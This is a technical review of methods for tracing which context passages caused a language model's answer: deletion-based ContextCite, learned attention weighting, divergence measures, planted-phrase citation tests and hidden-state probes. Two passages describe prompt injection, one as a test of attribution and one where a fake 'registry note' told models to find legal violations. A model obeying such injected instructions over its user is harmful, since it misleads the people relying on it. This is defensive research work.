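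The last term is a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero. Without it, 32 runs could not determine the weights of 100 or more sentences. Using the penalty assumes that only a few sentences matter, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this by removing sentences one at a time. Few removals changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. When the assumption holds, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

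In an example about the weather in Antarctica, ContextCite used 32 runs to score a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of their separate effects, as the linear formula assumes.

The weights measure how much each source changes the odds of the answer. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about a musician who had worked with the band King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. A source about the album had the highest weight, 1.82, which means that including it multiplied the odds of the answer by about six.

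With the 32 runs, attribution takes about 32 times as much compute as writing the answer. But the runs can happen in parallel, and the same runs can be used for every sentence of the answer.

### Similarity, attention and gradients under deletion

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with four other methods on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Each TyDi QA question is about a single Wikipedia article, HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one document, and CNN DailyMail has news articles to summarize. Two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, wrote the answers.

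The four methods were leave-one-out, the cosine similarity between each source sentence and each statement in the answer, the attention on each source sentence averaged over all heads and layers, and the size of the gradient at that sentence's tokens.

ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat all four on both scores. Average attention came close to it for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted these results without a table, and they did not rank similarity against attention or gradients in their discussion. The comparison is therefore good evidence that similarity is worse than deletion at predicting the effects of deletion, but it does not support a general claim that similarity is worse than reading attention.

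The comparison also put similarity matching at a disadvantage because the program embedded each sentence alone. One of the HotpotQA documents about King Crimson's collaborator contains the sentence "It was released by Kscope Music Records on 26 September 2011." This sentence gives the date needed for the answer but names neither the musician nor the album, so its embedding has little to connect it with him.

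The difference between Llama and Phi is more worrying for anyone who uses attention. The formula was the same for both, so a good result on one model is little reason to trust the formula on another.

ContextCite's own results held up in smaller tests on Mistral-7B and the much larger Llama-3-70B. Its LDS was lower when the sources were single words instead of sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on one another more than sentences do.

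### Finding the sentence that misled the model

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a document so that a model obeys them instead of the user. Because the cause of the model's response is known, these attacks can be used to test whether a deletion method finds it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that ContextCite ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time, both for handwritten instructions and for strings that a program had optimized, although their detailed results are less uniform.

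| Model and attack | Successful attacks tested | Injection ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| **Phi-3-mini, handwritten instructions** | 20 | 90% |
| **Phi-3-mini, optimized strings** | 22 | 85% |
| **Llama-3-8B, optimized strings** | 91 | 98.8% |

Pooling all the cases gives about 95%, mostly because of the large Llama set. The two Phi sets are too small for precise estimates.

In one miss, an injected instruction to mention 10-ball, a form of pool, changed an answer about a pool player only slightly. ContextCite ranked the instruction among the top three sources but not first. In another, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The test counted this as an error, but ContextCite was probably right, because the model refused even without the injected string.

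Deletion can also help with checking facts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to find the sentences that had caused an answer, then asked Llama-3-8B whether those sentences supported it. This procedure combines the two meanings of attribution, cause and support. The model recognized its own wrong answers better this way than when it checked them against the whole context. But a shorter context may have helped however the sentences were chosen. A comparison with sentences chosen by similarity would show whether the causal step made a difference.

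### Learning which attention heads to trust

Average attention may fail because attention weights carry too little information about causes, or because the average mixes useful heads with useless ones. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested the second explanation with a method called AT2. It gives every head its own coefficient and learns the coefficients from deletions. The score of passage $s$ is

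$$S(s)=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{lh}\,\bar\alpha_{lh}(s),$$

where $\bar\alpha_{lh}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to the passage, added up over the passage's tokens and averaged over the answer's tokens. If all the coefficients $\theta_{lh}$ are equal, this ranks passages exactly as average attention does, and the training starts from that point. It then adjusts the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining passages correlate as closely as possible with the logit of the answer's probability after random deletions.

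Training AT2 used 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, or 64,000 forward passes. After that, AT2 scores new answers without deletions. ContextCite uses at least 32 passes for every answer, so AT2 requires less total computation after about 2,000 answers.

One example shows why the heads need different coefficients. Phi-3.5-mini was given a report of an American football game and listed a kicker's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. Head 4 in layer 19 gave high weight to those three numbers in the report. Two other heads gave high weight to parts with no obvious connection to the answer. Average attention gave its highest score to a token that seemed arbitrary. AT2 and a ContextCite-style fit with 256 deletions gave high scores to tokens related to the field goals.

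Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on two question sets, one set of search queries with retrieved passages, and one summarization set. AT2 beat average attention and gradients on both deletion scores. It did about as well as using many deletions to make a separate fit for each answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the same kind of task.

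This experiment is the best evidence so far that attention weights can predict causal contribution. The weights were predictive even in a model where their average was misleading, so the weak results for average attention do not mean that attention is useless. But the useful heads have to be found for each model. The largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini and spread more evenly in Llama-3.1-8B. A rule such as "read the layers from the middle to just before the end" could suit one model better than another.

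AT2 is also fast. On Llama-3.1-8B, it took less than half the time of a forward pass and less than an eighth the time of a backward pass, even when it had to recompute the attention weights from saved hidden states. Unlike ContextCite, it needs access to those internal values. The comparison did not include embedding similarity.

The same method can trace an answer to the reasoning that some models write before they respond. With a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, AT2 again beat average attention and gradients.

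### Comparing whole distributions

Leave-one-out measures only what happens to the tokens that the model actually wrote. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, proposed a variant, ARC-JSD, that measures how the probabilities of all possible tokens change. It removes one sentence at a time and compares the model's distribution $P_j$ at each token $j$ of the answer with the distribution $P'_j$ after the removal. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, added up over the answer:

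$$\mathrm{JSD}(s)=\sum_j\Big[\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P_j\,\Vert\,M_j)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P'_j\,\Vert\,M_j)\Big],\qquad M_j=\tfrac12(P_j+P'_j),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that MIRAGE uses. The contribution of each token lies between 0 and 1 bit. If only two words are possible and removing a sentence changes the probability of one of them from 0.9 to 0.2, the divergence is about 0.40 bits.

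It would also be 0.40 bits if removing the sentence raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.9. A sentence that made the answer much less likely can therefore score as high as one that made it much more likely. The change in log-probability distinguishes the two cases because its sign differs.

Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD with four Qwen2 and Gemma2 models of up to 9 billion parameters. They counted how often the top-ranked sentence was the one the dataset marked as evidence. On average, ARC-JSD was about 10.7% more accurate than the comparison methods, which included MIRAGE and ContextCite. Because the test used marked evidence, it shows that a deletion method is good at finding supporting sentences, but not that ARC-JSD is better than ContextCite at finding the sentences that caused the answer.

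Li and colleagues report speedups of up to three times, but the advantage depends on context length because ARC-JSD needs a run for every sentence. The contexts in their TyDi QA sample had about 5 sentences, while those in MuSiQue, another set of questions that combine several facts, had about 94. ContextCite with 32 runs needed less computation for the longer contexts, though it was less accurate on this test.

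Li and colleagues also used the divergence to look for the parts of the model involved. They compared the output of each attention head and each feed-forward part before and after removing the top-ranked sentence. They used a technique known as the logit lens, which applies the model's own final step to convert each output into a distribution over words. The largest changes were mainly in the higher layers for attention heads, and in the middle and higher layers for feed-forward parts.

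A head's output can change without affecting the answer, so the researchers also tested the ranking by disabling heads. Disabling the ten highest-ranked heads changed the model's output by 2.23 on average, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The random-head result varied widely, with a spread of 0.76, so the test gives only modest support for the ranking. In Qwen2-1.5B, disabling higher-scoring components also reduced ARC-JSD's own accuracy more.

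Li and colleagues also compared the ranking with a measure of how much each layer moved the model towards its answer. This check is harder to use because they report rank correlations above 1, which are impossible and may come from a scaling error.

### Two passages that state the same fact

Suppose passages A and B both report the result of an election, and a model has to say who won. With both passages, the probability of its answer is 0.9. Deleting either one leaves the probability at 0.9, because the model reads the result in the other. Deleting both lowers it to 0.2.

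Leave-one-out gives A and B scores of zero, the same as an irrelevant passage. The top-1 drop has the same flaw, because it is zero whether a method ranks A or a passage about the weather first. The top-2 drop does show the difference, because removing A and B lowers the log-probability by about 1.5, while removing A and the weather passage doesn't change it.

ContextCite does better here because it sometimes removes both A and B. Over all four combinations of keeping or removing them, and ignoring the small penalty, the best linear fit gives each passage a weight of about 1.8. But each further copy halves the weight, since the answer changes only when every copy is missing. With ten copies, the weight would be about 0.007, and the penalty would reduce it to zero. The chance that any of 32 random deletions would remove all ten is also only about 3%.

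Cohen-Wang and colleagues hypothesize that repeated information could make their linear formula fail, and one of their examples may show this. Given a long article about the Australian politician Robert Askin, Llama-3-8B answered that he had represented the Liberal Party. The highest-scoring source received only 0.039, which implies that deleting it would change the odds of the answer by about 4%. The article may have made his party clear in many places, or the model may have learned it in training, and the score alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

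Li and colleagues interpret uniformly low scores as a sign that the answer came from memory or that the retrieved passages were irrelevant, and suggest warning the user. This would be a mistake in the election example, where the model took the answer from the passages and two of them supported it. News searches often return several reports of the same event, so the problem is probably not rare.

One remedy is to test what a passage can do on its own. Trinh and colleagues measure a method's top-ranked passages in two ways. Necessity is the share of the benefit of the context that disappears when these passages are removed, and sufficiency is the share that remains when the model receives nothing else. If $A$ is the model's accuracy with different contexts, they are

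$$\text{necessity}=\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{without top}}}{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{none}}},\qquad \text{sufficiency}=\frac{A_{\text{top only}}-A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{none}}}.$$

If we use the probabilities from the election example in place of accuracy, passage A has a necessity of $(0.9-0.9)/(0.9-0.2)=0$ and a sufficiency of $(0.9-0.2)/(0.9-0.2)=1$. These values fit the example well, because A is enough for the answer but not indispensable. Trinh and colleagues combine the two measures by taking the square root of their product, which gives A a score of zero, so it is better to report the two measures separately for duplicated facts.

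### Tests from 2026

Few recent studies use the same deletion test on both similarity matching and activation tracing. The closest is a comparison of ten methods by Abbas and colleagues. They first used edited passages to sort claims by whether they came from the context or from memory, then measured how well each method's scores separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The ten methods included an entailment classifier, which measures support, but apparently no cosine comparison of embeddings.

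The entailment classifier was no better than chance on any of the six models. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667. Methods that removed all the passages at once and compared the probability of the whole sentence averaged 0.67 to 0.70. The best method scored 0.79 by making the same comparison only at the disputed token, such as a date. The other words in a sentence are often predictable without any documents, so including them makes the effect of removing the passages harder to detect.

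Leave-one-out seems to be a weak guide to whether an answer came from memory, but the results are approximate because each model produced only 6 to 70 claims from memory. Abbas and colleagues also concede that their best measure reflects what the model had stored in memory rather than what it used to answer.

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), which also studies how to tell memory from context, gives further evidence that attention varies between models. Its detectors based on average attention to the context scored 0.846 on Mistral and 0.784 on Llama, while gradient size in each layer performed at chance. Those detectors did not have to choose between passages. For the separate problem of finding training documents, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25 found explicit factual links that gradient methods missed.

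Ding and colleagues' deletion test on QuoteSum is more favourable to matching, because comparing hidden states found more influential passages than plain attention did. But QuoteSum answers mostly copy their sources, which makes matching easy. Together with the ContextCite comparison, this suggests that how well similarity indicates cause depends heavily on how closely the answer follows its source.

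### Which methods deletion scores favour

Leave-one-out gets the best possible top-1 drop by definition, since it ranks passages by the quantity the score measures. ContextCite and AT2 have a partial advantage, because they learn from random deletions and the LDS tests them on random deletions. AT2 still has to predict effects on texts outside its training examples, so the test does not simply reuse the answers. A good result shows that a method can predict the effect of deletion, but not that deletion is the right measure of what the model used.

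The LDS can also give similarity matching a low score even when it finds the right source. Suppose one sentence with a cosine of 0.8 determines the answer, and 40 irrelevant sentences each have a cosine of 0.3 because they share its topic. Cosine similarity ranks the right sentence first, so it gets the best possible top-1 drop. But the sum of the cosines depends mostly on how many of the 40 sentences remain, so the LDS would be only about 0.4. The top-$k$ drop is therefore a fairer score for a method meant only to rank passages.

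Trinh and colleagues object that both scores are computed by removing passages, so they cannot show when a method underrates a passage whose content the model already knows. To measure this effect, they fine-tuned models on relevant documents and compared how four deletion methods ranked the same passages before and after fine-tuning. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was between 0.36 and 0.43, on a scale that gives the top ranks the most weight and scores identical rankings as 1.

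Trinh and colleagues call this change unfaithful, because they want a passage that contributes knowledge to keep its score whether or not the model also has that knowledge in its parameters. If the score is meant to measure causal contribution, the change is at least partly correct, because a model that has learned a fact depends less on the passage that states it. The result is a stronger objection to using deletion scores to choose citations, because readers still need the passage to check the answer.

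### What else a deletion changes

Removing a sentence can change the meaning of those around it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text that states that John lives in Boston and Charlie lives in New York, then continues, "He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. The answer to a question about San Francisco may then change because the text now contains a false statement, but the test would attribute all of the change to the sentence about where Charlie lives.

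ContextCite usually removes about half the sentences, and the model may process a text with so many gaps differently from an ordinary one. AT2's experiments instead kept the words in place and blocked all attention to them. This avoids shifting the position of the remaining text, but a pronoun still loses its antecedent when the model cannot attend to the name.

Earlier sentences in the answer can also hide the effect of deleting a passage. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When a program scores the second sentence, it leaves the first in place, so the model can still compute the age after the program deletes the source for the birth year. ContextCite would probably find no source for the age, although the answer depends on one. Tang and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in conversations with agents, and tracing back one statement at a time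 should help here as well.

Users can check for some of these problems. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend leaving a few deletions out of the fit and calculating the LDS on them before trusting the weights for a particular answer. A low score would show that the effects of the deletions are not additive, as when the context contains several copies of one fact. The check would not detect a deletion that changed the meaning of a pronoun, because the formula could still predict that effect well.

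Deleting a passage also would not reveal that the model copied a fact from it if the model already knew that fact, because the answer would change little. Replacing the fact with a false one, as Abbas and colleagues did, can show that the model was reading it from the passage.

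## Where similarity misleads, shown with planted and altered passages

Similarity matching can identify a passage that had no effect on the answer, or miss one that did. Ordinary documents rarely reveal either error, because the passage that supports an answer is often the one the model used. To tell support from use, researchers plant a phrase in a passage that does not support the answer, hide an instruction in the text, or replace a fact with a false one, and then check whether the answer or its citation changes.

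### On the topic but missing the fact

A sentence can match a passage well and still make a claim that the passage lacks. *CiteEval* (2025) gives the example of an answer explaining that a network hub repeats everything it receives, whereas a switch can identify and direct traffic. The cited passage supports the claim about hubs, but no retrieved passage supports the claim about switches, which the model presumably supplied from memory. A program that embeds the whole sentence would probably still attribute it to the cited passage, because both are about network equipment. Splitting the sentence into two claims would help only if the claim about switches then scored below the threshold when compared with the passage about hubs.

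An audit in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical research questions, suggests that partial support is common. The audit covered 4,649 citations of real papers by three recent models. A judge model rated 37.4% of the papers as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as not supporting it. A second judge rated 10.6% as not supporting it. The answering models chose these papers, so the figures are not error rates for similarity matching. But a paper that supports only part of a claim is almost always on the same topic, which is what embeddings capture best.

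### Influential text that does not resemble the answer

Suppose the context contains three sentences: "Ana Ruiz directed *Harbour Lights*", "Ruiz was born in Cusco" and "Cusco is a city in Peru". A user asks for the country where the film's director was born, and the model replies, "The director was born in Peru." The answer depends on all three sentences but shares no words with the first, so a matcher would probably pick the second or third. Adding the question to the search text would help here, because the question contains the film's title. It would not help with a longer chain in which a middle sentence shares no names with the question or the answer.

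A passage can also help a model by ruling out a wrong answer. In a diagram of possible citations, Wallat and colleagues show a model answering that Berlin is the capital of Germany and citing a document that states only that Bonn is no longer the capital. The model used the document, so the citation correctly identifies a cause of the answer, but it isn't faithful by their definition because the document does not support the answer.

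Misread sentences are harder to classify. If a leaflet warns against taking a drug with milk and the answer recommends milk, cosine similarity would probably find the right sentence, but an entailment classifier would reject it as support for the answer. Matching is more likely to fail when the misreading adds a name, as when a model takes "He resigned in 2019" to refer to the wrong minister. Cohen-Wang and colleagues discussed misreading as a hypothetical case, so it is unclear how often it happens.

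The clearest evidence concerns instructions. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, had open models decide human rights cases after adding a fake "registry note" to the end of the case facts, with an instruction to find a violation whatever the facts were. Across five models, 73.3% to 96.4% of verdicts matched the note. Each model would have reached some of these verdicts without it, because half of the thirty cases were real violations and a model that judged every case correctly would have matched the note half the time.

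A program that compared the model's legal reasoning with the case file would probably pick out the facts that the reasoning repeats, such as prison staff reading a detainee's letters. It might find the note if it searched only for the source of the verdict, because the note and the verdict both contain the word "violation". A deletion test would be a more direct way to find the cause, as with the injected instructions that ContextCite traced.

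### Phrases planted in the wrong document

In the best-known planting experiment, Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization, in particular for models that choose a citation just by matching words. They reasoned that adding irrelevant text to the context should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same.

The experiment used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries, and the documents were 100-token pieces of Wikipedia. For each question, a BM25 search retrieved 30 pieces, a second model reranked them, and Command R+ received the top five. Command R+ then predicted which documents were relevant and which to cite, wrote an answer, and wrote it again with citations.

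The researchers took a phrase that Command R+ had cited, usually about four tokens long, appended it to another document, and ran the model again. For a question about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model had answered "Carl Weathers". The researchers added those two words to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited the Nixon passage for the actor's name, along with the two documents it had cited before.

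They tried three kinds of document. The counts below come mostly from the published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025). The last column is recalculated to include answers in which the phrase did not reappear.

| Document with the planted phrase | Answers tested | Phrase reappeared | Altered document cited | Share of reappearing phrases | Share of all answers tested |
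|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random** | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| **Relevant but uncited** | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| **Cited for another statement** | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The phrase reappeared in only 63–70% of the new answers. Wallat and colleagues discarded the rest because those answers had no matching statement with citations to compare. This is reasonable, but the resulting percentages describe only answers that kept the phrase after the context was changed.

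Their abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that received a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that misstate where an answer came from. In the *Rocky* example, the model may well have taken the actor's name from the two documents it cited both times. The added citation shows that Command R+ will cite a document because it contains the right words. This makes its other citations less trustworthy but doesn't show that any particular one is wrong.

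The large gap between random and relevant documents also has more than one explanation. A page about *Rocky* with "Carl Weathers" added at the end gives a reader some reason to connect the actor with the film, while the Nixon passage gives none. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that citing an altered document might be faithful if the document contained enough to produce the claim. Command R+ cites an average of three of the five documents for each statement, so a weak connection may be enough for it to cite another.

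Planting a phrase may also change how the model computes the answer. In the second run, the model could have copied "Carl Weathers" from the end of the Nixon passage, in which case the passage would have helped cause the answer. Wallat and colleagues state that their test assumes this does not happen and that checking would require examining the model's internal states.

The experiment tested only the model's own citations, not an external matcher. A program that searched for the exact phrase would accept the Nixon passage every time. Two extra words would probably change an embedding of the whole passage very little, so a cosine matcher might do better than Command R+ did. This protection would be weaker for shorter chunks, because two words would change their embeddings more.

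### A replication with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. From each sentence of the model's answer, they took the four consecutive words with the most letters and appended them to a retrieved passage the model had not cited for that sentence. They also added a control run without the planted phrase. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the planted passage only in place of the original source.

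In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

The citation moved in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. The first three sets use Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers. These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+. The one-citation rule may explain much of the difference, but the models and scoring rules also differ. Khan and Bhuyan kept answers in which the phrase did not reappear, because the same four words reappeared in only 60–74% of their control answers, for which they had planted nothing.

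The control mattered most when the researchers planted a phrase in a passage that the model already cited for another sentence. When they counted every citation of that passage, the rate was 100% without the phrase, because they had chosen passages that the original answer cited. The rates of 79% to 90% with the phrase are therefore not evidence of frequent post-rationalization. When they counted only citations for the sentence that the phrase came from, planting it raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. For passages taken from unrelated questions, the control rate was 0.2%, so nearly all of the effect there came from the phrase.

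Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Two had about the same rates as the original model. The third, R-Search, was slightly worse on all four datasets, though the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, at 3.0 percentage points. The study could reliably detect differences of about seven points, so it could have missed smaller improvements. The agents normally run their own searches, but the researchers turned this off to give every model the same passages.

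These models are newer than Command R+, but they are small, and none is close to the strongest systems of 2026. Still, the results make it harder to dismiss the original finding as a quirk of one model. They fit van Dort and Heuss's suggestion that models may choose citations by shortcuts such as matching names. Khan and Bhuyan suggest another explanation. The planted words are in the passage, so a model told to answer from the passages might cite it because it is following that instruction. They did not check the flagged cases by hand to see how often this explanation applies.

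### Documents that contradict what the model knows

Abbas and colleagues measured how often claims came from a model's memory by altering the retrieved passages so that an answer from memory would differ from one based on the passages. Their program looks for a value, such as a year, that occurs in both the answer and the retrieved passages but not in the question. It replaces that value with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, and the model answers again. In 19% to 24% of cases, the new answer contained neither value, and the program discarded it.

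Small mistakes in editing the passages can distort the result. At first the program changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029, and a model that copied "2016" from the title would be counted as answering from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates of answering from memory.

The rates also depend on how far the new value is from the original. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when the program moved it by 2 to 5 years, 8.2% when the change was 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years. The smallest changes are probably the best guide to ordinary use, because models are more likely to keep the original date when the new one is absurd.

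The rate at which Qwen models answered from memory rose with size, from 1.2% at half a billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of 15.7%, nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so size is not the only factor.

The test had not allowed for 140 of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers, about a quarter of the total, which gave both the false value and the true one and included an objection that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the context. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20%. When three people judged a sample without seeing the labels, their majority view matched the program's 83% of the time. Most of the disagreements were over answers that followed the passage while objecting to it, which people tended to attribute to memory. More capable models may flag false facts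 more often, which would leave the test with fewer clear results.

The entailment classifier performed at chance level on this test. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. Their explanation fits ordinary documents but not the edited ones, because the program had removed the original value from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory had a citation to a passage containing the claimed value, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims from the context. Searching the cited passage for the claimed value would therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the classifier gave the claims from memory a higher average score (0.329) than the claims from the context (0.214).

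The classifier's failure therefore mostly shows that it missed wrong numbers, as many embeddings do. When unedited documents agree with the answer, even a perfect text comparison could not show whether the model answered from memory or from context. Deletion did not solve the problem either. With 64 deletions per claim, ContextCite scored 0.507 on the same model, where guessing gives 0.5.

Changing only the name of a source is a weaker test than changing a fact. Sadhu and colleagues gave models excerpts from American court decisions and asked which of five legal holdings a cited precedent stood for. Replacing the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe" changed 0% to 21.7% of answers, depending on the model. They interpret this as evidence that a model's verdict often does not depend on the authority it names. However, the rest of the excerpt stayed the same, so a model could have worked out the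 holding from the surrounding text.

### Detecting memory from hidden states

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* uses probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal values (its hidden states), to detect the source of an answer. Training them required examples with a known source, so the researchers built AttriWiki, a dataset in which only one source was available at a time.

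They started with 20,000 Wikipedia pages and picked out names of people, places and other entities. They tested whether the model could produce each name without being shown it, using three prompts: a direct question, a passage that stopped just before the name, and a conversation in which Alice describes somebody whose name she has forgotten and Bob supplies it. A name counted as known if the model produced it in any of the three tests.

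For a known name, GPT-4o-mini removed every mention from the passage, so the model could only answer from memory. For an unknown name, GPT-4o-mini kept the name in the passage and removed a different one. It then added an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", for the model to complete. This produced between 24,336 and 27,244 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

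The main probe learns a weight $\alpha_l$ for each layer, averages the hidden states $h^l$ with those weights, and converts the result into a probability that the answer came from memory:

$$\bar h=\sum_l \alpha_l h^l,\qquad p=\sigma\big(w^{\top}\bar h+b\big).$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe's F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.91 to 0.92 at the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Most of the weight fell on layers somewhat above the middle. Classifiers that used only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain only part of the result.

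Without further training, the probe was 94% to almost 100% accurate on two other question sets, SQuAD and WebQuestions. But a probe that only detected whether there was a passage would have been right every time, because the SQuAD questions came with a passage and needed one, while the WebQuestions questions had no passage.

The researchers tested for this shortcut by pairing questions that the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory. In a harder test, the irrelevant passage also contained the answer's exact words, which creates the same problem as a planted phrase. The probe's accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B was 72.4%, while a more complex probe's accuracy fell to 54.1%, close to guessing.

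When the model knew the answer and the passage also contained it, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. No independent label shows whether these attributions are right. The figure is close to the result with contradicting documents, where Qwen2.5-7B followed the false passage for 87% of the claims it could have answered from memory. The two tests used different data, so the agreement is encouraging but does not validate the probe.

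Relying on an irrelevant passage when the question required memory raised the error rate by up to about 70%, while relying on memory when the question required the passage raised it by about 30%. The probe classified which source each answer had relied on, so misclassifications would affect these figures.

Abbas and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about identifying a model's source at the moment it answers. They found that, while the passages were in the context, the probability of the disputed value and the spread of probabilities over possible tokens were almost useless for this. They attribute this to the model being confident either way. They did not test hidden states, which may contain information that the output probabilities lack. But AttriWiki may also have made the task easier, because its training examples never offered the model both sources at once.

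### What a successful probe leaves open

The probe distinguishes memory from context but does not identify a passage, so a citation system would still need another method to choose one. The probe also has to be trained separately for each model.

High accuracy shows that the hidden states contain information correlated with the answer's source. In AttriWiki, all the answers from memory are names the model had learned, and all the answers from the context are names it had not. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting how familiar a name is, or whether it has appeared earlier in the text. The tests with irrelevant passages make it less likely that these cues fully explain the accuracy, but accuracy drops when the passage repeats the answer, which suggests that repetition plays some part.

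Even a probe that correctly detects an answer's source might be reading something that has no effect on the answer. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, $u$ and $v$, that both equal 1 when the answer comes from a passage and 0 when it comes from memory. Later layers use only $u$ to choose the next word. A probe that reads $v$ would be right every time, yet setting $v$ to 0 would change the probe's prediction without changing the answer.

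Sadhu and colleagues decode a model's developing verdict from its hidden states after each sentence, but they do not claim that the model's representation of a legal authority causes the verdict. To support a causal claim like that, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

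## Interventions on the model's internal states

In the example with $u$ and $v$, ordinary runs cannot show which number the model uses, because the two are always equal. An intervention can, because it changes one state while keeping the input fixed, so any change in the output must come from that state.

### Activation patching

The usual intervention is activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

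1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the program saves its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum sentence again, but the program replaces one state, such as the output of a single attention head, with the one saved from the clean run.

If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the replaced state carried information that matters for the answer. To measure a partial effect, researchers take the difference between the logits of the two answers, $\mathrm{LD}=\text{logit}(\text{Paris})-\text{logit}(\text{Rome})$, and compute how much of the gap between the first two runs the patch closes:

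$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the difference is 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The score is then $(1+3)/(5+3)=0.5$, so the patch restored half of the preference for "Paris". A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it restored the preference completely. A component that works against the right answer gets a negative score. Zhang and Nanda recommend logits over probabilities partly because probabilities can miss such components.

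Copying a state from another run is more precise than setting it to zero. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain that the states for "The Colosseum is in" reflect that the sentence is in English, that it is about a place, and that the place is the Colosseum. Zeroing a state removes all of this. Copying the state from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and copying it from an Italian version of the sentence changes only the language. The choice of prompts is therefore very important, because the experiment can detect only components that respond to the difference between them.

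Copying clean states into a corrupted run tests whether those states are enough to restore a behaviour, while copying corrupted states into a clean run tests whether the behaviour needs the states they replace. Suppose a model writes a citation only if head A detects a matching name and head B detects a matching fact. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run doesn't bring the citation back, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either head in the clean run stops the citation. If either head were enough by itself, restoring A would bring the citation back, but corrupting A alone wouldn't stop it, because B would still work.

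That last case resembles the example of two passages that both report an election result, where deleting one changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it in real models, where "backup heads" become active when another head fails. They cite a measurement in which other components made up for about 70% of the loss. Disabling a head can therefore make it look less important than it normally is.

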